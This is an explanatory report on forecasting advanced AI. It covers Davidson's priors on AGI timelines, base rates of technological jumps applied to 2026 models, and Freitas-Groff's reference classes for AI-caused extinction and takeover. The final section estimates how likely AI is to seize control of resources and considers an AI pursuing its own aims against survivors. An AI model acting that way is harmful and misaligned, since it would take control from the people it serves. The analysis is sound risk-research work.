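For Davidson's forecast, n is 64 and m is 16, so the chance is 16/(X+79). A first-trial probability of 1/300 gives 4.2%, 1/100 gives 8.9%, and Laplace's 1/2 gives 20%, matching his figures. Before any failures, the formula gives an even chance of success within the first X−1 years, so someone who chooses 1/300 would have said in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of taking more than 299 years.

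The formula shows that decades of failed attempts are a weak argument for AGI being far off, though a common one. Someone who starts with an annual chance of 1/300 lowers it only to 1/364 after 64 years of failure, because they already expected a long wait. Failure lowers optimistic estimates much more. Under Laplace's rule, the annual chance falls from 1/2 to 1/66 over the same period.

A very low forecast therefore has to be based on something other than the decades of failure. To arrive at a 1% chance of AGI by 2036, a sceptic in 2020 would have needed a first-trial probability of about 1/1,520, which is equivalent to thinking in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of taking more than 1,500 years. The sceptic may have had other good reasons for that view. Two people who disagree about 2036 can use the formula this way to calculate how much they disagree about the difficulty of the problem.

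### Where 1 in 300 comes from

Davidson set the first-trial probability using four reference classes. He warns that the arguments from all four are fairly weak, and that he chose these classes because he could get a number out of them, not because they were the most relevant.

The class he trusts most consists of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Given this record, he thinks AI research should get at least about a 3% chance of achieving one of its central aims within a century. This minimum implies a first-trial probability above 1/3,000. A conservative estimate of a 25% chance within a century gives 1/300, and an optimistic estimate of 50% within 50 years gives 1/50.

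Another reference class, used to check the method, consists of about ten technologies that researchers were attempting in 2020 and that might transform society. If the method gave each of them a high probability, it would predict too many transformative inventions. Davidson expected fewer than 0.5 of these technologies to succeed in ten years, which caps the first-trial probability at about 1/100. If he expected fewer than 0.25, the cap would be 1/300.

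He also considers how often any development transforms work and society. He assumes that this has happened twice, and that the chance in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress. Since AGI is only one of the things that could transform society, its chance must be lower, and he puts it at 1/130 per year at most. This quantifies the common objection that AGI would be too momentous to be realistic. However, there are at most two past cases to draw on, and perhaps none was as large as AGI would be.

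The best data come from mathematics. AI Impacts studied how long notable conjectures stay open and found that an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. But Davidson doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Davidson's rating | Chance of AGI by 2036, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of scientific fields | Above 1/3,000; conservative estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most informative | Above 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% |
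| Technologies that fields were attempting in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly informative | Below 8.9%, or below 4.2% |
| Developments that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative | Below 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative | 6.4% |

Davidson did not combine these with a formula. He settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a best guess of 1/300, and said that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. Epoch AI's illustrated explanation, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), rightly puts the choice of reference classes among the most important parts of the framework. It mistakenly gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4% instead of 1/300; 4% is roughly the chance of AGI by 2036.

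### Counting research and computation instead of years

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson instead counts each 1% increase in cumulative researcher-years as a trial.

He uses percentages because of a standard economic model of research, in which the level of technology, A, grows at a rate of δ·L·A^φ. Here L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ measures how earlier progress affects the productivity of later work. Historical data suggest that φ is below 1, in which case A rises in proportion to a power of total researcher-years, and each 1% increase in that total raises A by a fixed percentage. If each 1% improvement in technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, then each 1% increase in research also has a constant, unknown chance of producing it.

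To set a first-trial probability for these smaller trials, Davidson assumes that his calendar-year estimate suits a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. AI research grew by about 11% a year, judging by the number of peer-reviewed papers. At that rate, each year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 64 years of failure then count as about 160 typical years, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40. With X at 300, the formula gives 40/499, or 8%, close to Davidson's own 7.9%. Faster growth adds both past failures and future trials, but the added failures matter less because X is so large.

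Computation grew faster still. Davidson's third version counts each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to train an AI system. The price of computation fell by a factor of a hundred billion between 1956 and 2020. By 2020, OpenAI had spent around $4.6 million on the computation to train the language model GPT-3. Davidson assumed that the price would fall another hundredfold by 2036, and that the largest training run would then cost between $100 million and $100 billion.

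It is hard to decide how much computation is equivalent to a given amount of research. OpenAI found that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a certain score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is about five and a half halvings, during a period when total researcher-years roughly doubled. If one doubling of research is equivalent to about five doublings of computation, as this suggests, the chance of AGI by 2036 is around 10%.

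Davidson also tried three comparisons with biology. The first assumes an even chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years, and gives 12%. The second uses the computation performed by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, and gives about 17%. This estimate is higher, even though its target requires far more computation, because Davidson starts counting failures only once a training run uses as much computation as a brain performs in two weeks. Developers had passed that point only recently, so there were few failures to count. The third spreads most of the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between two weeks of a brain's computation and that of all evolution, and gives 22%. The average of all four approaches is 15%. Davidson concedes that the biological comparisons depart from the spirit of the exercise, since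 the person in isolation is not supposed to know how much computation AGI might need.

For his overall estimate, he gave 30% weight to each of the three ways of counting trials and 10% to AGI being impossible. He then adjusted the weights according to how well each version had predicted the lack of AGI by 2020. For example, suppose a forecaster starts with equal weight on first-trial probabilities of 1/10 and 1/100. The first implied a 12% chance of 64 failures in a row, and the second a 61% chance, so their weights become 17% and 83%.

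The result was 7.5%, which Davidson rounds to 8%. For his low estimate of about 1%, he uses a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, ignores computation, and assigns a 20% probability to AGI being impossible. For his high estimate of 18%, he uses a first-trial probability of 1/100 and mostly late start dates, and assumes spending of $100 billion on the largest training run.

His central estimate for AGI by 2100 was 20%. In the forum discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one commenter recalled that this report implied much later dates for AGI than Open Philanthropy's other work, and thought that such beliefs had made little difference to the organisation's grants for technical research. If so, the estimate influenced the debate more than it influenced strategy.

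### Is research a series of independent trials?

Many readers object to assuming that every year has the same chance of success. One critic of Epoch's explanation argued that the earliest attempts at any invention have essentially no chance, and that success becomes nearly inevitable once the prerequisites are in place. Another reader replied that Thomas Edison tested thousands of materials for the filament of a light bulb, each with a similar chance of working. The critic answered that Edison's search came after decades of work on electric lighting, and that inventors in ancient Greece could have tried for centuries without success. Both seem partly right, because giving each trial the same chance of success may be a fair model of the final search but not of an invention's whole history.

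Davidson agrees that AGI was less likely in 1957 than in 1970, though his basic model implies the opposite. He therefore built versions in which researchers must complete several independent tasks, sometimes in a fixed order. The chance of AGI then starts very low, rises for some decades, and slowly declines. If the chance of success within the first century stays the same, the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two tasks, and to 6.9% with a hundred. The extra tasks shift probability from the early years, which have already passed, to later ones.

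This reply works only if the forecaster has no idea how many tasks remain. If they know that three independent tasks are unfinished after 64 years, and apply Laplace's rule to each, the chance of finishing all three by 2036 is 20% × 20% × 20%, or 0.8%. Progress so far therefore matters a great deal, and the method ignores it.

An academic reviewer argued that if AGI takes three breakthroughs, the forecaster should recalculate the inputs after each one. The reviewer added that the chance of success would change if a government turned against AI research or attacked a country that seemed close to AGI, and suspected that ten clever people could think of many more such factors. Davidson accepted that his estimate is one perspective and probably omits considerations nobody has thought of. He also argued that any reasonable alternative to his probability distribution would change the result by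 less than a factor of two, but he called that argument inconclusive.

### Missing failures and the role of judgement

Davidson's most important reference class contains only successes. Fields that pursued an ambitious goal and gave up are harder to find, and nobody knows how many there are. A median of 75 years would on its own suggest a first-trial probability of about 1/76, and Davidson tries to allow for the missing failures by making his conservative estimate four times lower. But no data determine the size of that correction, and it may be far too small if most ambitious fields fail.

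Further research could reduce this problem. Davidson suggests listing the central aims of many scientific fields and counting how many they achieved. He also proposes taking the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century and checking whether his method would have been well calibrated. Such a test would help more than refining the mathematics further.

For now, the key input, the first-trial probability, is a judgement. Raising it from 1/1,000 to 1/100 raises the calendar-year result from 1.5% to 8.9%, and someone who chose different reference classes could choose a value outside this range. The academic reviewers suggested several other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead cheaply into gold. The robustness checks cannot remove this dependence on judgement. When asked whether the method would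 also give alchemy a respectable chance, Davidson answers that a forecaster would choose an earlier start date, a lower first-trial probability and more weight on impossibility. That is sensible, but it relies on the forecaster's judgement rather than the formula to avoid an absurd result.

Robin Hanson opens his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by observing that readers of less than ideal mathematical papers have to dig for key assumptions scattered through the text. The version of the report that Davidson published three months later lists the inputs in tables, and readers can change any of them in an online tool to see how the results change.

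The reviewer who raised the three breakthroughs called the report the most serious attempt at the question they had seen, but would not bet money on its conclusions. They also objected to reducing so much uncertainty to a single probability, since that hides how little confidence anyone should have in it. Davidson replied with an example in which investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Of five equally credible models, only one implies that AGI is near. Investing has an expected value of 3/5, so someone who maximises expected value doesn't invest. But someone who wants to limit their worst regret does, because they could lose 2 by not investing and only 1 by investing. Two people can therefore accept the same models and still disagree about AI strategy.

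### The same formula at the start of 2027

If nobody builds AGI by the end of 2026, there will have been 71 years of failure, counting from 1956 through 2026. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI in the next ten years, through the end of 2036, would then be 10/380, or about 2.6%. This calculation is original to this report. Davidson's preferred range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 gives 0.9% to 5.6%, and counting researcher-years gives about 5% if the field keeps growing at 11%. Davidson made a similar adjustment in 2021, and his overall estimate fell from 8% to 4.6% when he assumed there would be no AGI by 2025.

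Almost all of the fall from 4.2% to 2.6% comes from having fewer years left, since the annual chance only goes from 1/364 to 1/371. The calculation also leaves out what AI systems did in the meantime, including solving a Millennium Prize problem, so it would still give 2.6% if the best system of 2026 could barely write a paragraph.

Davidson deliberately excluded the achievements and methods of AI research, estimates of how far the field has come, comparisons between AI systems and the brain, and the opinions of AI researchers. He wanted a starting point that people could agree on before arguing about such evidence. He also says that a prior of this kind is of little use when the excluded evidence is reliable and informative. For instance, it would be a poor way to predict the release of a phone whose maker has announced the date.

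The formula can also show how much of a disagreement comes from the excluded evidence. In a 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the median date for AI displacing humans was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned group. The formula gives a median wait of X+n−1 years after n failures. If the count starts in 1956, a first-trial probability of about 1/360 gives the sceptics' date, but no first-trial probability gives 2045, since even Laplace's rule implies a median wait of 68 years from 2023. The comparison is rough, because the study's question was not about AGI, and a later start date or rapidly growing computation could shorten the wait. Still, it suggests that the sceptics' date is close to what a person might believe without looking at AI at all, while the concerned group's date depends heavily on how they interpret AI progress.

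### What should move a forecaster off the prior

A 2.6% probability of AGI by 2036 is odds of about 1 to 37. To raise that probability to 20%, a forecaster must see evidence that is about nine times more likely if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't, and reaching 50% requires evidence that is about 37 times more likely. Events of 2025 and 2026 should count as evidence to the extent that they would be surprising if AGI were still many decades away.

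Davidson wrote in 2021 that AI was not close to human performance at work such as scientific research, running a company and writing a novel, and treated this gap as a reason to lower the estimate for the next few years. The Navier–Stokes solution of September 2026 makes that reason much weaker for at least part of scientific research. Forecasters should give more weight to evidence that covers many kinds of work, such as steady growth in the time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate). The finding that nearly all groups of forecasters underestimated recent progress also matters, because it doesn't depend on one striking result. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research would matter even more, because it would undermine the assumption that the future will resemble the past 70 years of human effort.

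Growth in spending, chips and the number of researchers is a good reason to abandon the calendar-year figure of 2.6%. But a forecaster who counts trials by research or computation has already included this growth, and would count it twice by raising the estimate again.

A sceptic can also justify an estimate below the prior by naming several abilities that AI still lacks and showing that each is hard for a different reason, as in the example with three unfinished tasks. But multiplying the tasks' probabilities is only valid if the tasks are independent. If the same training methods keep improving mathematics, programming and planning together, the remaining gaps may close together too, and a forecaster who multiplies their probabilities will then expect AGI much too late.

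## How often technologies jump ahead of their past trends

Davidson's formula estimates when AGI might arrive, but people preparing for it also need to know how much warning they will get. If AI improves steadily, they can study a weak version of each dangerous ability before anyone builds a strong one. If one developer's system jumps far ahead of the trend, everyone else has less time to react, and that developer may gain abilities that no rival or government can counter. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts argues that one party could probably gain a decisive advantage only through a large jump, so the value of preparing for that outcome depends on how likely such jumps are.

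Researchers disagree about how often technologies jump ahead of their past trends, so AI Impacts looked for a base rate in the history of technology. It published the results in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it last revised substantially in 2020.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts calls a jump above a past trend a "discontinuity" and measures it by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

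The investigators noted every jump of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly broke with it. They had to judge this by eye.

Measuring jumps in years of progress at the previous rate makes it possible to compare technologies as different as bridges and bombs. But the result depends on how fast the field was moving before, so a modest improvement in a stagnant field can equal centuries of progress, far more than a very large improvement in a fast-moving field, which may equal only months.

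### What the investigation found

The investigators started from inventions that people suspected of causing a jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and then looked for historical data on related measures. They collected 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more. They contained 88 such jumps in total, but only 14 were both large and robust, and those 14 came from ten events.

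| Event | Measure | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, 1956 | Airspeed record | 19 years |
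| Whitney's cotton gin, 1793 | Cotton ginned per person per day | 10 to 25 years |
| Penicillin | US deaths from syphilis | None over 10 years |
| Chess programs, 1984 to 2018 | Rating of the best program | None over 10 years |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Errors in image recognition | None over 10 years |

Before the telegraph, messages crossed the Atlantic by ship, and ships were getting faster only slowly. The first transatlantic cable equaled two thousand years of progress at the past rate, and a second cable in 1866 equaled another 1,335 years. Nuclear weapons were an even larger jump in energy per weight, which determines how much destruction one aircraft can carry. They do not seem to have been a clear advance in energy per dollar, though the evidence on cost is weak.

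The two AI cases are less reassuring than they look. The investigators had only two earlier years of contest results to compare with AlexNet, the neural network whose victory in an image-recognition contest set off the boom in deep learning. Error rates had already been falling quickly in those two years. In chess, AI Impacts had earlier noted a jump of just over five years in 2007, which falls below the threshold.

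### From a count to a probability

On average, each trend had about 0.001 large robust jumps a year, which implies a 2% chance of at least one jump in 20 years (1 − 0.999^20). This average weights every trend equally, whether its record is short or goes back thousands of years. Pooling all the years of all the trends gives a rate of about 0.0002 a year, or 0.4% over 20 years, but ancient centuries with poor data dominate that figure.

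For an ordinary technology, 2% is only a rough upper bound, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. The estimate could also be too low, since the investigators followed some trends for only a short time and may have missed jumps outside that period.

The 2% also applies to a single trend, whereas a jump in any of several AI abilities, including hacking, weapons design, persuasion and AI research itself, could matter for strategy. If 20 independent trends each have a 2% chance of jumping within 20 years, the chance that at least one does is 33%. The true figure would be lower because AI abilities tend to improve together, but a planner concerned with all of them should not rely on the 2% figure.

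Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. After reading up on each, he judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably had not. He classed the jumps in 12 technologies (24%) as big. Excluding printing, the first big jump came an average of 88 years after 1750 or the technology's beginnings, whichever was later. From this, he estimated a rate of about 1% a year for technologies that have a big jump at all.

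That is ten times AI Impacts' rate, mostly because it excludes the centuries before 1750. When Sempere counted from the first mention of each technology, the average wait was 1,055 years and the rate fell to 0.001 a year, the same as AI Impacts'. He also counted whole technologies, such as aviation, which contain many separate trends and so have more chances to jump. He relied on his own judgement where AI Impacts required data. For example, he counts the arrival of printing in Europe as a big jump, but AI Impacts found the evidence on book prices too ambiguous.

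Sempere guessed that a third of his big jumps would meet AI Impacts' standard for large and robust ones. Someone who had worked on the AI Impacts investigation replied that it had covered eight of his technologies and found jumps in three, all large and robust. This is consistent with his guess, though eight is a very small sample. If 8% of technologies ever have such a jump, and each of those has a 1% chance of one per year, then a technology picked at random has about a 1.5% chance over 20 years. The two studies therefore roughly agree when both are limited to large, robust jumps.

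For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to a 30% chance that such a jump ever happens, at a rate of 2% a year if so, or 10% over 20 years. He said he had not made this adjustment in a principled way. Before finishing its count, AI Impacts reviewed the usual reasons for treating AI as a special case and was unconvinced. One such reason is that a developer could copy a new AI system thousands of times as soon as it works. AI Impacts replied that this is true of nearly all software, and that the copies usually replace something only slightly worse.

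### The choice of measure and curve

Critics can object that the choice of measure can make a jump appear or disappear, and the investigation's data support this. Sixteen of its trends track a feature that is only loosely connected to a product's purpose, such as the size of a ship or the height of a tower. Thirteen of those had a jump of ten years or more, and eleven had a large one. Six trends track how well a product does its main job, such as how much cotton a worker can gin in a day. Only two of those had a jump, and neither was large.

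A sudden leap on an AI benchmark does not necessarily mean a sudden leap in AI's effect on the economy. But a jump in one narrow feature can still change a war, as the jump in explosives' energy per weight did. Forecasters should choose the measure that matters to the decision at hand before they look for jumps.

The shape of the past trend is a choice as well. A linear trend adds the same amount each year, and an exponential trend the same percentage. In a hyperbolic trend, the percentage itself rises as the level rises, so the curve shoots up to infinity at a definite date. All three can describe a record that stands at 600 units and is rising by 2 a year, but they give different sizes for the same jump five years later:

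| New record | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 units | 95 years | 81 years | 70 years |
| 6,000 units | 2,695 years | 687 years | 265 years |

The choice matters mainly for large jumps. On this hyperbolic curve, no jump could exceed 300 years, because the curve reaches infinity within that time.

How far ship sizes jumped ahead of their past trend depends on the curve used to fit it. Between 1637 and 1876, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made eleven jumps of 10 to 100 years relative to a linear or exponential trend, but none relative to a hyperbolic curve that also fits the data. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous civilian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one.

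A forecaster can limit this freedom by testing how well each curve predicts data it was not fitted to. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI tested eight curves this way on four measures of AI ability. On three of the measures, a pair of straight lines fit best, one for older models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Several steadily accelerating curves did almost as well. On the fourth measure, a single straight line did best. So even after careful testing, forecasters can still disagree about what counts as ahead of trend in AI.

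A reader of Sempere's post made the more basic objection that archives contain a smooth curve behind almost any event, but the people affected may never have seen it. European ships grew steadily for centuries, and the reader asked whether progress looked continuous to the Aztecs. A smooth trend therefore gives warning only to people who follow it and act on it. AI companies measure their unreleased models, so they see the next point on the curve before governments do.

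### Two candidates from 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it judged the model's hacking skills dangerous and wanted defenders to fix their software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of them test whether a model can exploit a software flaw. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead.

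The choice of measure matters here too. Epoch AI could not tell whether Mythos Preview was also a leap in finding software flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with that budget. In curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

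The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model was on trend given its greater size and the time elapsed, but that the renewed ability to build larger models effectively breaks the trend. If so, outsiders could anticipate some jumps by watching how much computing power developers buy.

The second candidate is a jump in general capability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into a single score, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Epoch AI's newsletter that week reported a record score of 174. The trend line predicted about 168 for that date. At 14 points a year, the six extra points would put Fable 5.2 five months ahead of the trend,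 at the upper edge of Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record. None of the 13 record-setting models used to fit the line was more than a month and a half ahead of it, though a fitted line tends to run close to the points it was fitted to.

AI Impacts' method measures from the previous record and gives a smaller jump. GPT-6 Astra held that record, at 169, and Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) had covered the model by 3 September. Fable 5.2 beat it by five points a little over two months later. Five points is a little over four months of progress, so the discontinuity is about two months.

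Part of the difference between five months and two may come from changes in the index's scale. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, and earlier scores can shift by a few points, according to Globaia, a site that charts the data. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, three points below its later score. If the whole scale moved up by three points after Epoch AI fitted its trend line, that shift accounts for half of Fable 5.2's lead over the line.

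The jump also did little to improve Anthropic's position. By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched the score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and neither met the standard expected of an employee.

### Faster progress without a jump

A trend can also get steeper without making a large jump, and the steeper trend may matter more than a jump. When the Fairey Delta 2 broke the airspeed record, it was 19 years ahead of trend. The record then rose by 129 miles an hour each year, compared with 16 before.

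Something similar happened when OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI's trend line for these models started about five points above its line for older models, which is about nine months of progress at the older models' rate of 6 points a year. The new line was also steeper, so by November 2026 it was more than three years ahead of where the old line would have been, although no single release had jumped ahead by even one year.

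Many people worry about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. AI Impacts noted that such a loop is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step comes only a little faster than the one before, even if the whole process seems like an explosion to onlookers. The rarity of discontinuities is therefore poor evidence against such a loop.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for such an effect inside Anthropic in autumn 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this very uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of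 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

### Is ten years the right threshold?

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, ten years of progress at the current rate would add 140 points. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and Fable 5.2 scored about 48 points higher. A ten-year jump would require a single release to gain almost three times that much.

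Another commenter on Sempere's post made a similar calculation when the largest AI projects cost around $100 million. A secret trillion-dollar project would have cost ten thousand times as much. But at the rate training runs were then growing, it would have been slightly under four years ahead of the trend, so AI Impacts' method would not have recorded it.

A ten-year threshold suits warships and bridges, where a decade of progress was often modest, but in AI it excludes almost every event that a government might need to respond to. Faster AI progress does not make the law or the people who maintain software work faster, so the time they need to respond would be a better threshold. In cybersecurity, that time may depend on how soon attackers can download a comparable model. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that the best freely downloadable model was about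 as good at hacking as the best restricted models had been six to seven months earlier, so a seven-month jump is large compared with that delay.

Lowering the threshold makes most of the historical base rate unusable, since AI Impacts did not count jumps of a few months, and old records are rarely precise enough to show them. AI's own short record contains a nine-month jump with the first reasoning models and, about a year and a half later, a seven-month jump in hacking with Mythos Preview. Both were already famous when Epoch AI measured them, so the sample has the same selection problem as AI Impacts' trends. It is still a better guide than the 2% figure for planning a response to AI, and it suggests preparing for jumps of six months or more every few years.

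## Past cases used to predict what advanced AI would do

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff looked for evidence in six reference classes, ranging from the arrival of humans on new continents to recalls of faulty cars, to forecast two outcomes of superhuman AGI. One is human extinction. The other, which Freitas-Groff calls takeover, is the share of the resources now available to people that AI would come to control. A large share would not necessarily be a disaster, because people might still decide how the AI systems use those resources.

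### The six classes

| Class | Chance of extinction within 50 years | Share of resources controlled within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| More capable species | 0 to 67% | Near 0 to 50% |
| Known extinction risks | 0 to 0.056% | No estimate |
| Governments and corporations | No estimate | 4.7% to 50% |
| Earlier inventions | 0.61% to 6.3% | 1.25% to 17.8% (chance of transforming society) |
| Existing AI systems | 0 to 0.1% | 34% to 69% |
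| Product defects | Near 0 to 58.5% | No estimate |

The 67% is the share of megafauna genera (groups of related species of very large animals) that died out soon after humans arrived. Counting species rather than genera gives 50%. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average for a great ape species is 50% divided by eight, or 6.25%. Averaged over all 450 or so primate species, it is 0.11%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Freitas-Groff quotes, makes the same point with chimpanzees, which are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them.

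This class is relevant because most arguments that AGI would be dangerous are about intelligence in general, so if they are right, they should also hold for intelligent animals. But humans killed off other species partly by hunting them and spreading disease, which may have no equivalent in AI, and mammoths could not shape humans the way humans can shape AI. The fifty-year figures also depend on how fast AI would act. Humans took thousands of years to do this damage, so Freitas-Groff gives half the weight to the assumption that AI would be as slow, under which the fifty-year figure is practically zero. The other half goes to the assumption that AI would get through the equivalent of human history in fifty years, because it would perform as many computations.

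In the forum discussion of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a reader suggested that the other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared would be a closer comparison because, unlike elephants, they competed with our ancestors for the same food and land. Freitas-Groff had looked into this and thought that perhaps one of about 18 such species (about 6%), the Neanderthals, died out because of *Homo sapiens*. The evidence was too unclear to include, since a changing climate may have killed off most of these species and some interbred with our ancestors.

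Known extinction risks, such as asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and biological attacks, give much lower figures. The highest estimate, 0.056%, comes from extending the pattern of deaths in past bioterrorism to an attack that kills eight billion people. These risks are a natural benchmark for anyone who thinks extinction is hard to bring about whatever the cause, since almost everyone has to die at around the same time. But unlike an asteroid, an AI with its own aims might look for survivors, so Freitas-Groff expects this class to understate the danger.

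Governments and corporations can do things no individual can, so they are arguably the only superhuman agents so far. They control a lot of resources. Government spending, for example, is about 44% of the American economy. Because they are made of people, it is hard to say which resources belong to the organisation and which to its members.

Freitas-Groff considers the last two classes in the table the least informative about extinction. For existing AI systems, the estimate extrapolates from a database with at most a few dozen incidents in which AI systems killed people, and none of the statistical distributions fitted the data. The published figures also contain errors. The highest fifty-year risk is the same as the highest ten-year risk, although the annual rate behind both implies 0.5% over fifty years. The data on products are good, but their relevance to extinction is unclear. American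 regulators or manufacturers recall 58.5% of car models within fifty years, while the chance of dying from recalled meat is about one in five billion. AI is a product and may well have defects, but recall rates depend on how strict a society is about safety as well as on how dangerous the products are.

### From six classes to one range

Freitas-Groff combines the classes with weights chosen by judgement. More capable species get the most weight, known extinction risks come second, and the rest get far less. The weighted average chance of extinction is 3.75% or 0.032%, depending on the kind of average.

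The first figure is an arithmetic mean, which large values dominate. The arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%. The second is a geometric mean, found by multiplying the odds together and taking a root, so a very low estimate lowers the result as strongly as a high one raises it. The geometric mean of the same two values is about 0.1%. A single estimate of zero would make the result zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next-lowest value. The choice between the two averages changes the answer by a factor of more than 100, nearly as large as the gap between the two groups in the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues.

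The arithmetic mean seems the better choice if a weight of 30% means a 30% chance that the class is the right guide to AI, because the rules of probability then require multiplying each class's estimate by its weight and adding the results. A geometric mean makes more sense if the estimates are all noisy measurements of one quantity, but a recall rate and an asteroid frequency hardly measure the same thing.

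The headline range for extinction by 2070 is wider still, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas-Groff does not derive either end, but says they come from different ways of combining and interpreting the reference classes. A forecaster who relies almost entirely on known extinction risks will end up near the bottom of the range or below it. One who relies on humanity's record with large animals, averaged over the four genera of great apes, gets 67% divided by four, which is almost exactly 1 in 6. The fifty-year figures count from the invention of superhuman AGI, so they apply to 2070 only if AGI had arrived by about 2020. A later expected arrival lowers the probability of extinction by 2070, but not the probability that it ever happens.

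For takeover, the range is 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%. Freitas-Groff was surprised that takeover came out so much more likely than extinction. The estimates differ because species, states and companies have often taken over resources, whereas humans have never gone extinct. Freitas-Groff concluded that reference classes make the risk large enough to take seriously, but that most of them do not support a probability of extinction above 50%. In the discussion, Freitas-Groff gave personal estimates higher than all of these priors. The method allows this because the priors are only a starting point.

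### Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

People have invented many things that might have seemed capable of ending humanity, but none has done so. Freitas-Groff selected from a list of historic inventions those that could plausibly have been expected to cause extinction. The published results imply that 81 of them had existed for at least fifty years.

Zero extinctions in 81 cases gives an observed frequency of 0%, which is too confident. The remedy, as in Laplace's rule, is to start the record with some imaginary cases. A Beta(a, b) prior adds *a* imaginary extinctions and *b* imaginary survivals. After *n* inventions without an extinction, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is

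**a / (a + b + n)**

Freitas-Groff uses Beta(0.5, 0.5), a standard choice for someone who knows very little, and gets 0.5/82, or 0.61%. Laplace's own choice, the uniform prior, is Beta(1, 1) and gives 1/83, or 1.2%. So two priors that both claim to represent ignorance differ by a factor of two, and other priors differ far more:

| Prior | Chance before any invention | Chance after 81 without extinction |
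|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 1.2% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0.61% |
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.1% | 0.093% |
| Beta(1, 99,999) | 0.001% | 0.001% |

The first two rows start from a 50% chance that the first threatening invention kills everyone, which few people would accept. Freitas-Groff agrees that the result is probably too high and suggests treating it as an upper limit. The 81 inventions barely change the estimate of someone who starts at one in a thousand.

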